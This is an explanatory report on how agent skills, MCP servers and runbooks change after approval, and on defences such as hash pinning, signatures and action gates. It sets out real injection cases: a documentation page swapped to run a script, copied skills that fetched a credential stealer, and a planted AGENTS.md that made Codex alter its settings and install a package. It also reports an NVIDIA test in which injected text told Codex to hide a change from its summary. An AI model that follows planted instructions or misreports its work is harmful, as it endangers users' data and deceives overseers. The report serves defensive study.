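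Servers with silent changes had about three times the odds of a serious weakness in their code. Kraishan checked 294 findings of all severity levels by hand and only 165 were real, so some of the serious weaknesses were false alarms. The real findings were mostly careless settings, such as leaving a server open to the network without a login. Kraishan interprets the link between silent changes and weaknesses as a sign of poor maintenance. If so, frequent silent changes are a reason to inspect a server more closely, but not evidence of tampering.

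## What has happened when content was changed after approval?

Most changes to MCP servers and skills are ordinary maintenance, and few cases of harm have been documented. Security companies found nearly all of these cases, and several of those companies sell protection against the problem they describe, so independent checks of their figures are important.

### A documentation page that changed after review

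The security company AIR tested the problem on members of the public. Niv Hoffman and Or Nevo of AIR published the company's report, *The Story of Skills*, on 22 June 2026, and say the experiment took less than an hour to prepare. *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026) compares the report with the public record on GitHub. AIR's skill, brand-landingpage, interviewed users about their brand and then built them a web page with Stitch, a Google design tool.

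The skill's folder contained no harmful code. Its first steps were for the agent to consult the Stitch documentation online, treat it as authoritative, install whatever was missing and not trouble the user with the details. Hoppe points out that an honest author would write much the same guide for a new product that changes often. The only thing wrong was the address, which was on a domain that had "stitch" in its name but belonged to AIR, whereas Google hosts Stitch on its own domain.

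The Hacker News reports that the link at first led to the genuine Stitch documentation. AIR submitted the skill to a GitHub collection of 156 skills with about 36,000 stars, and the maintainers accepted it after a few days. The skill then appeared with the whole collection's star count. AIR also paid for an Instagram advert aimed at marketers, salespeople and designers. Once enough of them had installed the skill, AIR replaced the page behind the link with instructions to download and run a script. The script sent the user's email address to AIR and did nothing else.

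The folder that the maintainers had approved never changed. Before the swap, a careful reviewer could have noticed that the domain wasn't Google's, but only by looking up the real product's domain. After the swap, anyone who reopened the page could have seen the new instructions, but nobody was responsible for checking it. The skill's users were unlikely to check either. *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Alon Hertz, a researcher on a separate project that traced such installations to coding agents: "Agents treat vendor docs as ground truth and don't question them". Hertz adds that their human supervisors don't either.

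### Which of AIR's claims others have confirmed

AIR says it reached about 26,000 agents, some of them on corporate accounts. It counted the email addresses its script sent back, and nobody outside the company has checked the count. AIR also has a commercial interest in the result. In the press release for its $50 million funding round, AIR (2026) advertises a "firewall" for agents and a marketplace of add-ons it has vetted.

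On skills.sh, a public directory of skills run by the cloud company Vercel, the listing for *brand-landingpage* (2026) shows 27,500 installs. That is close to AIR's figure, but it counts installs, and a person can install a skill and never use it, in which case the agent never opens the link. The count may also include people who installed the skill after the experiment, since Hoppe found the file still in the GitHub collection in September. Together, the two numbers make it plausible that AIR reached thousands of agents, but they don't confirm 26,000. AIR's claim that it could have taken full control of every agent is also unconfirmed. A script can do only what the agent's permissions and the computer's protections allow.

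AIR also says that every scanner it tried rated the skill safe, and public scan records mostly support this. Two of these records are audits in Gen Agent Trust Hub's *brand-landingpage* (2026), which skills.sh displays beside its listings. Another is in Tessl's *brand-landingpage*, a listing in a second directory. The ClawHub marketplace has a nearly identical skill called Brand Frontend. Implexa's *brand frontend*, a copy of the ClawHub listing, shows that the file inside still uses the name brand-landingpage, although nobody has established that AIR published the ClawHub skill. Scan results for that skill appear in ClawHub's *Brand Frontend* (2026) and on the marketplace's security page for it.

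| Scanner | Skill examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gen Agent Trust Hub, 23 April 2026 | A copy of brand-landingpage | Safe |
| Gen Agent Trust Hub, 2 May 2026 | The copy in the popular collection | Safe |
| Snyk, as shown by Tessl | brand-landingpage | Passed, no findings |
| ClawHub's own scanner, 19 April 2026 | Brand Frontend | Suspicious, medium confidence |
| NVIDIA's SkillSpector | Brand Frontend | Seven findings of low or medium severity |
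| VirusTotal, which combines many antivirus products | Brand Frontend | 64 of 64 found nothing |

In its April audit, Gen Agent Trust Hub listed AIR's domain as the vendor's own and the installation as standard procedure. ClawHub's scanner warned that the skill would install software whose source the listing didn't name, and advised users to verify the source first. SkillSpector flagged the skill for installing software before asking the user. Neither ClawHub's scanner nor SkillSpector identified the domain as an impostor, but a user who took ClawHub's advice might have discovered it. The claim that "every scanner passed it" is therefore true of the scanners AIR reports on, but at least one other scanner gave users a reason to stop.

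### Copied skills that turned malicious

In July 2026 an attacker used the same delay between review and harm to steal passwords and access keys. The main account is *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* by Zenity Labs, the research group of a company that sells security for AI agents. The attacker imitated Paperclip, a popular AI tool whose makers publish skills alongside it.

- 2 July: The attacker registered a web address resembling Paperclip's and copied the whole project into a GitHub account with a similar name.
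- 5 July: The copied skills began to collect installs on skills.sh. They were still identical to the originals.
- 6 July: The attacker added malicious code to the surrounding program but left the skills alone.
- 11 July: The attacker placed an installation guide in seven locations among the skills. It directed agents to download a program from the attacker's server and run it.
- 30 July: The attacker added a second route, so that the program also ran automatically when someone installed the copied project.
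- 2 August: Vercel and Microsoft, which owns GitHub, removed the skills and the project within 12 hours of hearing from Zenity.

Between 5 and 10 July, a reviewer of the skills would have found exact copies of legitimate files. The only warning signs were the misspelt web address and the unfamiliar account. From 11 July the malicious command was in plain text, but in a guide that the agent opened only when Paperclip needed installing. Some of the skills didn't include the guide and instead directed the agent to another skill, which directed it to the guide. A reviewer who read only the main file of one of those skills would have seen a description of ordinary tasks.

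The same attacker also published two packages on PyPI. Outside researchers caught the first in under two hours and the second in under one, whereas the skills stayed malicious for about three weeks and were on the registry's list of trending skills for part of that time. A likely reason is that the packages contained the password-stealing code, which package scanners can recognise, while the skills contained only instructions for where the agent could get it.

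Zenity ran the skills on isolated machines and watched the attacker's server deliver a program that searched more than 100 locations for passwords and keys. This is good evidence that the attack worked, but Zenity identifies no victims and says it doesn't know how many there were.

### Why 1.7 million installs are not 1.7 million victims

By 2 August, skills.sh showed more than 1.7 million installs for the family of copied skills. The number of installs is very different from the number of victims, although the headline of TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* can lead readers to equate the two by putting "1.7 million downloads" in the same sentence as "victims".

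The counter records every install, so a developer who installs a skill on a laptop and a server adds two. An automated test system that reinstalls the skill every morning could add one a day. An attacker who wants a place on the trending list also has a reason to inflate the number.

The total also adds up several skills that people probably installed together. On 11 July, the leading skill showed 7,800 installs, and the six skills averaged about 7,770 each (46,600 in total). If people had chosen skills one at a time, some would probably have been much more popular than others, so the similar counts suggest that most installs were of the whole set. The 1.7 million total averages about 283,000 per skill, which fits Zenity's observation that several individual counters stood near 300,000, though even this figure counts installs rather than people.

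Not every install put someone at risk. People who installed the skills before 11 July received clean copies and probably kept them unless they updated. Later copies could do harm only if the agent opened and followed the guide, or the user installed the attacker's version of Paperclip. Someone already running the genuine program may never have triggered either.

The true number could still be large, since a single stolen key can open a whole company's systems. Removing the instructions from the registry didn't end the exposure, as Zenity warns that copies may remain in other collections and on users' machines.

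### An email tool that began copying messages

An MCP server had already become malicious in this way in September 2025. The package, postmark-mcp, let agents send email through the mail service Postmark, which had not published it. Koi Security, a company that examines software add-ons, reported that the first 15 versions worked as described, but the next one, 1.0.16, added a line of code that sent a hidden copy of every email to an outside address.

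The tool users had approved still delivered messages to the right people after the change, so nothing in the agent's behaviour would have prompted anyone to look. Comparing the two versions would have revealed the new line at once. The code change is documented, but Koi's estimate that about 300 organisations were affected is a guess, based on some 1,500 downloads a week and the assumption that a fifth of them were in active use.

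### A trusted file name in a trusted folder

Sometimes a user approves a location rather than specific text, so an attacker only has to put something there. In October 2026 the company Forever Security stopped a customer's coding agent from installing function-color, a malicious package. According to Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder*, the agent was following an AGENTS.md file in the customer's Downloads folder, and nobody knew how the file had got there.

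Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, follows an AGENTS.md file only in a trusted folder, and the Downloads folder becomes trusted once the user has worked there. The customer's agent therefore behaved as designed. No approved text had changed, but the approval covered any AGENTS.md file that later appeared in the folder.

Trusting the Downloads folder in this way is risky because websites can save files there without a click. Operating systems normally ask the user before running a program from the internet, but Mynavi News' *CodexとClaude Codeに攻撃の恐れ、悪意ある指示ファイルで不正コード実行* (2026) explains that this protection doesn't cover text files. Clubic's *Codex et Claude Code peuvent être piégés par un fichier* reports that the security news site BleepingComputer checked a demonstration and received a harmless file without a click. This independently confirms that websites can deliver files this way, but it doesn't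 show that the customer's file arrived that way.

Forever's researchers then replayed the attack on an isolated machine, mostly with a harmless stand-in for the malicious package. In more than 90% of attempts, whatever the task, Codex changed its own settings and then installed the package. The file's 13-kilobyte length and its resemblance to ordinary engineering guidelines seem to have helped, as Codex refused a short request to install the package. The new settings applied to the whole computer, so later sessions in other folders also ran the attacker's command, and deleting the file would not have reversed the change.

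For Claude Code, the researchers wrote a different file, with instructions to route the agent's traffic through a server they controlled. This gave them the user's login token. Claude Code complied in about half the attempts. The two rates don't show how much safer one product is than the other, because the files and goals differed, and both rates come only from Forever.

Forever also reports that about half of its customers at least sometimes run a coding agent in the Downloads folder. One security firm's customers are not a random sample, but the habit is evidently not rare. A user who looked in the folder could have found the planted file, but a text file is easy to overlook among old downloads.

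The researchers argue that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, since an agent is supposed to follow the instruction file in its folder. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes a test in which the company's security team built a malicious software library that wrote its own AGENTS.md file into a project. The file contained instructions for Codex to add a five-minute delay to the program and leave the change out of its summary. OpenAI similarly concluded that this added little to the risk of using a compromised library, and NVIDIA accepts that the attacker's code was already running when the file was written. That reasoning is weaker in Forever's case, where the attacker may need only a web page that can save a text file.

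### Services that could redirect many agents at once

Some sources are worrying even without a known attack, because one edit would reach so many agents. Moltbook's self-updating skill is the best-known example. Every agent that joined had accepted whatever the site might publish later. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI security, warned early in 2026 that Moltbook's users had better hope the site's owner never turned on them and nobody broke into the site.

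Context7 supplies coding agents with current documentation for software libraries. In 2026, Noma reported a flaw: people who listed a library there could add custom instructions for agents, and Context7 passed these on unfiltered along with the documentation. A builder who approved Context7 was probably thinking of the company that runs it, but in practice was also accepting instructions from strangers who had listed a library.

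An abandoned web address can have the same effect. After the Stitch experiment, AIR looked for skills that relied on dead links and registered the addresses itself, which required no action from the skills' authors or users. Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Air* reports that this reached 925 skills and roughly 134,000 agents, and says AIR took control of those agents. Sequoia is an investor in AIR, the figures are AIR's own, and the second figure counts agents that had installed the skills. AIR could choose what those agents would find at the links, which is less than controlling them.

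### Why scans before installation missed the changes

Anthropic warns in its documentation for skills that "even trustworthy Skills can be compromised if their external dependencies change over time." A scan before installation can't detect these changes because it examines a fixed package at one moment.

More frequent scans would have helped in only some of these cases. The copied Paperclip skills and postmark-mcp did change, so a scan of each new version could have detected the change. AIR's folder stayed the same, so daily scans of it could have returned the same result every time. A scanner would have had to follow the link and check the page again after the swap, because the page showed genuine documentation until then. The file in the Downloads folder was never installed, so a skill or package scanner would not have run.

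Attackers can also test malicious skills against a scanner before publishing them. Three weeks before AIR's report, the security consultancy Trail of Bits got malicious skills past ClawHub's detector, Cisco's scanner and all three scanners on skills.sh. According to The Hacker News, Trail of Bits concluded that a scanner judges one fixed package, while an attacker can keep adjusting the package until it passes.

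Using several scanners is less of a safeguard than it sounds because they rarely all agree. The Next Web's *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* cites research in which seven major scanners all agreed on fewer than one in 500 of their combined warnings. Scanners look for different things, so some disagreement is natural, but a builder who sees one warning and six passes has little basis for deciding which to believe.

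A clean scan result may also reveal little about what a skill instructs an agent to do. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* identifies 705 skills that passed a scan even though their instructions call for actions that the paper's policy forbids. The number depends on how strict the policy is, and these skills should not all be counted as attacks, because a legitimate skill can call for an action that a cautious company would not allow.

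On the day of the scan, AIR's skill differed from a legitimate one only in who owned the domain. A stricter scanner could reject every skill that sends an agent to an outside page for installation steps. That rule would have stopped AIR's skill in April, but it would also stop legitimate skills written the same way.

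## Can builders approve each version before the agent uses it?

Builders can approve each version of any text they can copy. Someone approves a fixed copy, called a pinned version, in advance, and the agent uses it until someone approves another. Software teams already treat code this way. Srivastava argues that an agent shouldn't take instructions from a source with looser change control than the systems the agent can modify have.

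### Approving the runbook, step by step

1. Copy: the team downloads the page through the same program the agent will use, because some servers return different text to a browser.
2. Review: someone who knows the system reads the copy and considers what would happen if the agent followed each line literally.
3. Hash: a program computes the copy's content hash, a short value that in practice changes whenever the text does, and stores it with the copy.
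4. Compare: at each run, the harness computes the hash of the live text and compares it with the stored one.
5. Refuse: if the two differ, the harness keeps the new text out of the model's context. It uses the approved copy instead or wakes an engineer.
6. Review the difference: the reviewer sees the old and new text side by side with the changes marked.
7. Approve again: if the change is acceptable, the team stores the new copy and its hash. Otherwise, the old approval stands and someone corrects the page.

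Suppose the on-call team approves its memory-pressure runbook on 1 March, and on 20 March someone adds the line about deleting and recreating the stack. An alert arrives at 3 a.m. on 24 March. The harness fetches the page, finds that its hash differs from the approved version's, and gives the model the 1 March copy. The agent follows that copy and restarts the service, and the harness leaves a message for the team. In the morning, the reviewer sees one added line. If a colleague wrote it for human readers, the reviewer can ask for a backup check before the deletion step and approve the revised page. If nobody admits to writing it, the team has reason to investigate.

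Srivastava's sample code uses SHA-256, a standard function that turns a text of any length into a 256-bit hash. Nobody knows a practical way to write a second text with the same hash. Lowering a threshold from 95% to 60% produces an unrelated hash, but so does correcting a comma, so a mismatch doesn't show how much the edit matters.

The team has to store the hash where the page's editors can't change it, since anyone who can edit both the page and the hash can make them match. The harness also has to hash the exact text it gives the model. If it checks one download and then fetches the page again for the model, the page can change in between.

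A team can also avoid the live fetch by mirroring the pages, which means keeping approved copies on a server it controls and pointing the agent there. Srivastava recommends this for vendor documentation. The agent never receives unapproved text, and it can keep working if the vendor's site goes down. But without a live fetch, the agent can't detect a mismatch when the vendor revises a page, so the team has to check the original regularly.

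### What a hash proves and what a signature proves

The team can confirm that a text is the one it approved by checking that the hash matches, whereas a valid signature shows only that the holder of a particular key issued the text, whether or not anyone on the team has read it.

Suppose the wiki signs each page with the editor's key when the editor saves it. If an intruder alters the stored page without that key, the page will fail the check. But if an engineer with editing rights adds the deletion line, or an attacker adds it from the engineer's account, the harness will accept the page because an authorised editor's key signed it. A hash comparison would block both edits until someone reviewed them.

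*WebAgents* (Fenoglio, Gjoreski and colleagues, 2026) likewise says that a valid signature on a downloadable agent program ties the content to a key but doesn't establish that the signer is trustworthy or the program safe. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (Metere, 2026) adds that a signature on a skill shows only that someone endorsed it at some point, not that it behaves as described.

Signatures are more useful when the reviewer signs instead of the writer. A company with hundreds of agents could have its reviewer sign each approved copy, and every agent would need only the reviewer's public key to check the signatures. Srivastava recommends signing approved instructions, but the sample code that follows compares hashes and never checks a signature. Metere's scheme also numbers the versions and rejects any version older than the latest it has seen.

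### Approval for tools, build files and whole runs

*ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) proposes an extension to MCP in which users approve each version of a tool. The tool's provider signs a definition containing the name, description, inputs, version number and required permissions. The user's software verifies the signature and stores a hash of the definition once the user approves it. The software requests approval again if there is a new version or if the definition changes under an old version number, which it records as tampering. In the published pseudo-code, these requests show the new definition without comparing it to the old one, so a hurried user may not notice what has changed.

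ETDI is a design with prototype code, and Bhatt and colleagues report no measurements of how well it works. In one of their examples, a wallpaper tool keeps its name and version number while its operator changes the program on the server to search the user's documents for financial information. The signed definition can include a hash of the tool's technical interface, so a change to the interface would require new approval. But if the operator changes only what the program does, the signed definition, including this hash, stays the same. The version check would then miss the change, though the user's software might still block access to the documents by enforcing the tool's permissions.

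*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness that requires human approval for build files. A build file, or Makefile, lists the commands that turn source code into a working program. An agent may edit one, but only a human can approve, or "bless", it. The bless command hashes the Makefile, any files it explicitly includes and the scripts it calls, then stores the result where no agent session can write. Any later edit to those files cancels the approval, and the harness refuses to run the Makefile until a human blesses it again. The model also can't add arguments to the approved commands.

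L3M's broader rule is that whoever can write an action must not be able to authorise it. For a runbook, this would let any engineer edit the page but require someone else to approve it for the agent. Eisenach and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of the approval still depends on the person giving it. The hash also doesn't cover files that the scripts download while running.

In WebAgents, the user approves a complete configuration for each run. The user's software records it in a Run Plan, which lists the exact program, its signer, the permissions, the model, the tools and any personal data the program may use. Just before the run, the software checks everything again. If anything no longer matches, it blocks the run instead of updating the plan. Including the model is sensible because two models can act differently on the same instructions.

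Fenoglio and colleagues tested WebAgents with 716 deliberate violations, such as altered programs and expired permissions, and 295 comparable legitimate cases. The system blocked every violation and accepted every legitimate case. The researchers then switched off individual checks. Without the final recheck, the system blocked only 31% of the 55 violations that involved changes to an approved plan.

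Those results show that the final check is necessary, but not how often the system would wrongly block ordinary use. Fenoglio and colleagues built the violations from 61 templates of their own, used simulated models and services, and did not test a compromised runtime. In their tests, the automated checks before a run took a median of less than half a second for each of three programs, excluding the time people spend deciding what to approve.

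### Keeping a skill fixed during a session

An agent that can write files may be able to rewrite its own instructions. Metere proposes freezing each skill for the session once the agent has loaded it. If the agent tries to edit a skill, the harness requests human approval and records the attempt, whether or not the edit is approved. An approved edit creates a new skill that someone must verify before the next session.

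The rule also prevents an agent from loading a tested skill, altering it and continuing under the old test result. Metere ties each result to the hash of the skill that passed, so any edit invalidates the result. Under this system, Moltbook's skill could not update itself without supervision.

Metere's experiments test a different part of the proposal, whether the harness's log matches the changes that agents made to a set of files, so they provide no direct evidence about freezing skills. The pages that a frozen folder links to can also still change. AIR's skill would have satisfied the rule throughout the company's experiment, because AIR changed only the documentation page.

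### Approving everything a skill depends on

ClosureBound, the monitor that Zhu and Wang designed to close the authorization-transfer gap, computes its fingerprint from a map of the skill's instructions, files, packages, tools, models and outside services, and the connections between them. If a skill used to run a package through a restricted helper and now runs it directly, the fingerprint changes even though the list of components is the same.

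An approval in ClosureBound specifies that fingerprint, the task, the permitted effects and an expiry time. When the agent tries to make a payment, the monitor prepares a single-use reservation. Immediately before sending the payment, the monitor rebuilds the map, compares the fingerprints and checks the recipient and amount. It uses up the reservation and sends the payment only if everything matches.

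The monitor translates different ways of paying into a common description, so the same limit applies whether the agent pays through a bank's API or its website form. If the agent proposes a shell command and the monitor can't determine the payment's recipient, it blocks the command or confines it to a sandbox. If the connection fails after the request has gone out, the monitor records the outcome as unknown rather than treating a second payment as safe.

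Zhu and Wang's proofs assume a complete map, authoritative version information and a final check that can't be separated from the action. They also assume that every protected action passes through the monitor and that the monitor describes each action's effects correctly. Finally, the hashes and signatures must be secure, and the people in charge of the keys must manage them properly.

A complete map of dependencies is especially hard to make for skills, because an agent may discover what it needs only while working. For example, the instruction "follow the vendor's current installation guide" creates a dependency that won't appear in any package list. The map may group some components inside a larger one with a fixed identity, but it can't leave them out.

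In Zhu and Wang's evaluation, 32 of the 40 synthetic cases contained an unsafe action. Zhu and Wang ran the same cases with weaker versions of the monitor to see which checks were necessary.

| What the monitor checked | Unsafe actions allowed, out of 32 |
|---|---|
| Only the skill's description and list of contents | 32 |
| The identity of the main skill | 26 |
| All dependencies, at loading | 20 |
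| The effect, just before it happened | 16 |
| Dependencies and effect, at preparation only | 8 |
| Everything, with a recheck just before the effect | 0 |

The last two rows differ only in the final recheck, which illustrates why an earlier check isn't enough. But Zhu and Wang warn that the table doesn't measure accuracy, because they wrote the cases and chose which checks to remove.

A program also checked a small mathematical model of the monitor, with two versions of the dependencies, two versions of the outside service and a few other choices. It examined every reachable combination, 84,608 states in all, and found no violation of the safety rules. Each of six deliberately weakened monitors broke a rule. The model contained no real package manager, MCP server or bank, so the result doesn't show that ClosureBound would find hidden dependencies in real skills, work reliably across several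 machines or avoid blocking useful work.

### Srivastava's test of filters and integrity checks

Srivastava compared filtering with version checks in 100 scenarios. The agent's instructions were legitimate in 60 of them, and in the other 40 someone had changed the source to add a harmful action.

| Defence | Harmful changes caught, out of 40 | Legitimate runs blocked, out of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 0 |
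| Content filtering | 14 | 2 |
| Instruction source integrity checks | 37 | 4 |

A content filter, which looks for text that seems malicious, can't easily catch the line added to the runbook, because blocking every such line would also block real repairs. A filter that checks the agent's proposed action has the same problem, since the agent has permission to delete stacks. The edit is suspicious because nobody approved it, and neither the text nor the action shows that. A hash comparison detects the edit without interpreting the text.

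The large difference between 14 and 37 is therefore plausible, but the exact numbers deserve little weight. Srivastava was testing a defence that he recommends, and he doesn't name the model or the filter, publish the scenarios, or explain how he decided that a defence had caught a change.

Srivastava says the integrity checks missed three edits that changed thresholds or conditions without introducing a new kind of action. A strict hash comparison would have caught all three, because changing one digit changes the hash. The article's sample code compares hashes, but after a mismatch it blocks only five listed actions, including deleting a stack and reducing capacity. An edit that made the agent restart a service too often could pass, since restarting isn't on the list. This code would have missed all three edits only if they all led to unlisted actions, and Srivastava doesn't say whether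 they did.

The number of blocked legitimate runs is also hard to reconcile with the code, which refuses any action based on a source labelled external. Thirty of the 60 legitimate runs used vendor documentation or other web pages. If these were labelled external, the code would have blocked all 30 runs, but Srivastava reports only four blocked. Perhaps he first turned the outside pages into approved internal copies, or tested a different program from the one he published.

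### The cost of reviewing every change

Version approval takes little computation, but people have to read the changes. If a hypothetical team has 40 sources that each change once a month, and each review takes 15 minutes, one reviewer would spend 10 hours a month. Requiring two reviewers would double that. If only ten of the sources can lead to privileged actions, such as deleting infrastructure or paying money, reviewing just those ten would take one person 2.5 hours a month.

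Until someone reviews the new version, the agent either uses the old instructions or stops. The old instructions are a good fallback if the new edit is malicious or trivial, but a poor one if the infrastructure has changed. An expiry date, as in ClosureBound's approvals, at least prevents the agent from using an old copy forever.

Approving each version also delays corrections. If the team reviews changes once a week and edits arrive at random times, the average correction waits about three and a half days. Suppose a vendor discovers that its published command deletes customer data and publishes a safe one within the hour. An agent reading the live page would get the safe command at its next run, but an agent with a pinned version would keep using the dangerous one until the team approved the change. The team therefore needs a way to suspend an approval without waiting for the next review.

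Reviewers may also start approving changes by habit. Metere argues that people who must approve every irreversible action will eventually accept every request, but he offers no measurements. Reviewing new versions should produce fewer requests than reviewing every action, but the work can still become monotonous. If one edit in a thousand were harmful (an invented rate), a reviewer who saw 40 edits a month would see a harmful one about every 25 months.

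Showing reviewers only the changed lines gives them less to read, but they can then miss how a new line interacts with an old one. Zhu and Wang suggest approving a range of versions in advance if a trusted description limits what those versions may do. An instruction to use the "latest" version doesn't count as such a range. They also accept automatic renewal if an existing policy permits the new version's effects and the system issues a new approval for it. This saves time, but the policy must be correct for versions that nobody has read.

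### When a service changes behind the same address

A builder can keep a copy of a runbook, but not of a bank's payment service. Zhu and Wang distinguish a service's address, its declared interface and the software running behind them. With many services, the builder can see only the address and the interface. If the operator starts sending customer data to another company without changing either, every hash in the builder's records will still match.

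Ordinary maintenance can have the same effect and may explain some of the changed responses that Chen and colleagues found in MCP tools with fixed server versions. A builder could have approved every line of those servers' code and still missed the change.

For confidential or irreversible work, Zhu and Wang recommend evidence of which software the service is running, a contract, enforced by the service, that limits each transaction, or confirmation by a human. The service's operator has to provide the evidence or enforce the contract, and the builder may be unable to make it do either. Human confirmation doesn't need the operator's help. Someone can check the recipient and amount before the agent sends a payment, but can't see what the service will do with the data afterwards.

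## What can be controlled when the content must stay live?

Some sources are useful only because they are current. During an outage, a vendor may use its status page to tell customers which region to avoid, and an agent with last week's copy would send traffic to the wrong place. A builder can't pin such a page, so new text will reach the agent before anyone approves it. The builder can still limit which actions that text can trigger.

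Suppose the on-call team decides that its runbook has to stay live too. We can then test each control against the same two edits, the added instruction to delete the stack and the change that lowers an existing deletion threshold from 95% memory use to 60%.

### Fixing the plan before reading the page

Most agents choose each action after reading the result of the previous one, a pattern that developers call ReAct, short for reasoning and acting. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that this is the wrong default for agents that use websites. A shop's page can mix text from the shop, sellers, reviewers and advertisers, and the model reads all of it just before deciding what to do next. They propose an alternative called compile-and-execute:

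1. The model reads the user's request and a description of the operations the website offers, but none of the site's pages.
2. It writes a complete program containing every action and every branch.
3. An interpreter runs the program, and no model decides which step comes next.
4. If a step requires judgement about some text, such as whether a review is negative, a second model reads the text. This model has no tools and can only return a value in a format the program specifies.

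If a user asks for the best noise-cancelling headphones under $200, the program might search the shop, discard anything over $200, sort the rest by rating and put the first pair in the basket. An instruction in a review to ignore the budget and buy a $2,000 pair has no effect, because the program doesn't include that option.

Outside text can therefore supply values and select among existing branches, but it can't add an action. Piet and colleagues compare the attacks this prevents to running arbitrary code, and the remaining attacks to tampering with a program's data. In one of their examples, an agent has to approve a code change if the second model judges it valid. Text inside the change could fool that model and cause the program to approve bad code, but it could not make the program email the company's passwords to a stranger.

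CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues published in 2025, is an earlier design based on the same separation. A privileged model writes the plan, a quarantined model handles untrusted data, and an interpreter enforces rules about which data may flow into which actions. These rules add some protection for values. For example, a rule could prevent an address found in an email from becoming the recipient of a confidential file, even if the plan includes sending that file to someone.

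Debenedetti and colleagues evaluated CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which tools have named operations such as sending a message. Piet and colleagues point out, however, that in a browser a click at the same spot can open, buy or delete a product, depending on the page. Fixing a sequence of clicks in advance therefore doesn't determine what those clicks will do. The on-call agent avoids this problem because its tools have names like "restart service" and "delete stack".

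### When the page is supposed to shape the plan

The runbook agent, by contrast, can't write its whole program before reading the runbook, because the runbook contains the steps. Piet and colleagues call such tasks "Replan-Needed" and give the example of a request to read one's emails and complete every action item in them. They consider compile-and-execute unsuitable for these tasks, which can be hijacked unless the text that supplies the plan is trustworthy. They also assume that a website's owner is honest and only third parties attack, so their defense doesn't cover a harmful edit by the page's own publisher.

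Piet and colleagues present evidence that many web tasks need no replanning. Six annotators went through the 860 tasks in WebArena, a benchmark of simulated websites, and judged whether someone could write a program for each task in advance. They found that 699 tasks (81%) needed no model while the program ran, the other 161 needed one only to interpret text, and none needed a new plan. But nobody ran an agent on these tasks, and the annotators assumed that every site offered a complete set of documented operations. WebArena's forum has enough documented operations for only 33% of its 129 tasks. The absence of "Replan-Needed" tasks also reflects what WebArena's designers chose to include, so it is weak evidence of how often companies ask agents to follow runbooks.

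If the team reviewed the runbook and then turned it into a program, it would again be approving a fixed version. To keep the page live, the team would have to write its own program and let the page supply only certain values. When an alert fires, the second model would read the runbook and return the name of the affected service and one of three remedies: restart, scale up or wake an engineer. If a colleague corrected a service's name in the runbook in the afternoon, the agent could use the new name that night.

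In this design, the added deletion line can't delete anything because the program has no deletion step. At worst, the second model picks the wrong one of the three remedies. But Srivastava's team wanted the agent to delete stacks in some incidents, and if the program offers deletion as a fourth remedy, the added line can lead the second model to choose it. The changed threshold gets through even more easily, because the page is allowed to supply thresholds.

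A fixed program also can't follow a new and useful step, such as clearing a cache before a restart, until someone adds it. It handles unexpected results badly too. In a case Piet and colleagues describe, a search for "COVID location tracker" finds nothing because the project's description omits the word "tracker". A ReAct agent would try a shorter phrase, while a fixed program fails unless its author foresaw the problem. Switching to an ordinary agent at that point would make attacks possible again. Piet and colleagues suggest stopping, writing a new program from the error code without showing the model the page, or asking the user to let the agent continue with fewer permissions.

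An easier measure is to put markers around outside text and tell the model to treat everything inside them as data. Joshi includes this in a checklist for harness builders and reports that Joshi's own harness fails the item. The markers would offer little protection with a runbook, because the agent has to follow the text inside them.

### Limiting actions by the source of the instruction

A builder can let the live page inform the agent and trigger actions that are easy to undo, but require an instruction from an approved source for privileged actions. The wiki could tell the agent to restart a service or give the service more memory, but deleting a stack would require a separate page whose hash the harness checks. The added line then fails, whoever wrote it, and corrections to ordinary steps still take effect at once. Srivastava's sample code, which blocks five listed actions after a mismatch,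 is a simple version of this rule.

The harness needs a reliable way to recognise a privileged action. In *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, Taneja and Weber (2026) describe a gate made by their company, Pheo, that examines each command just before it runs. The gate uses fixed rules rather than a model to assign the command to one of 33 classes, such as deployments, changes to secrets or destructive commands. If several classes fit, the most severe applies. The gate never reads the skill or page that prompted the command, so reassuring wording there can't influence it. Commands in 13 of the classes can never run unattended. The rest can be allowed to do so for a particular resource after building up a clean record.

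Taneja and Weber also show that approving the commands written in a document isn't enough. They had an agent follow the documentation of 39 real skills in a sandbox and recorded the 144 commands it ran. Only two of the commands appeared word for word in the documentation, and 50 (34.7%) belonged to a class that was missing from the code examples in that skill's documentation. In a separate test, they chose 53 skills that the ClawHub registry had cleared but that described an action the gate never allows unattended. The agent attempted such an action in 23 of them, and the gate stopped all 23.

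These results come from the vendor's own tests, in which an agent followed ordinary documentation and nobody tried to defeat the gate. The gate checks one command at a time, so it can miss harm that only a sequence of commands would cause. It also runs on the same computer as the agent, so the agent could in principle switch it off. Where the cloud provider can enforce the rule, it is safer to give the agent credentials that don't permit deletion and keep the stronger ones elsewhere.

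A clean record is also weaker evidence than it seems. If an action fails with probability p, the chance of ten good results in a row is (1 − p)^10, which is still about 5% when p is 25.9%. Taneja and Weber conclude that ten clean approvals can't rule out a failure rate of one in four at 95% confidence. By the same formula, ruling out a rate above 1% takes 299 clean runs. If the agent reads live text, all those runs may have followed an earlier version of the page, so they are weak evidence of what the agent will do after the next edit.

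A gate of this type can check what action the agent is taking, but not which text led to it. To apply the source rule, the harness has to track which text influenced the agent, which is difficult because the model mixes everything in its context. Some designs label untrusted text and whatever the model produces after reading it. Piet and colleagues warn that such labels tend to spread until they cover nearly everything. Once the on-call agent had read the live wiki, the harness would have to treat every later action as influenced by it, so the agent could never delete a stack.

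The team could avoid this by handling deletions in a fresh run whose context holds the alert and the approved deletion page but nothing from the wiki. The first run could request a deletion but not specify how or when it happens. The fresh run would take the stack's name from the alert, because otherwise someone could still choose the target by editing the wiki.

### Limiting values and frequency

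A list of permitted actions can't stop the changed threshold, which affects only how often the agent deletes a stack. Limiting the agent to reversible actions has a similar weakness, since a runbook instruction to restart a service whenever memory use passes 40% could keep the service down all day.

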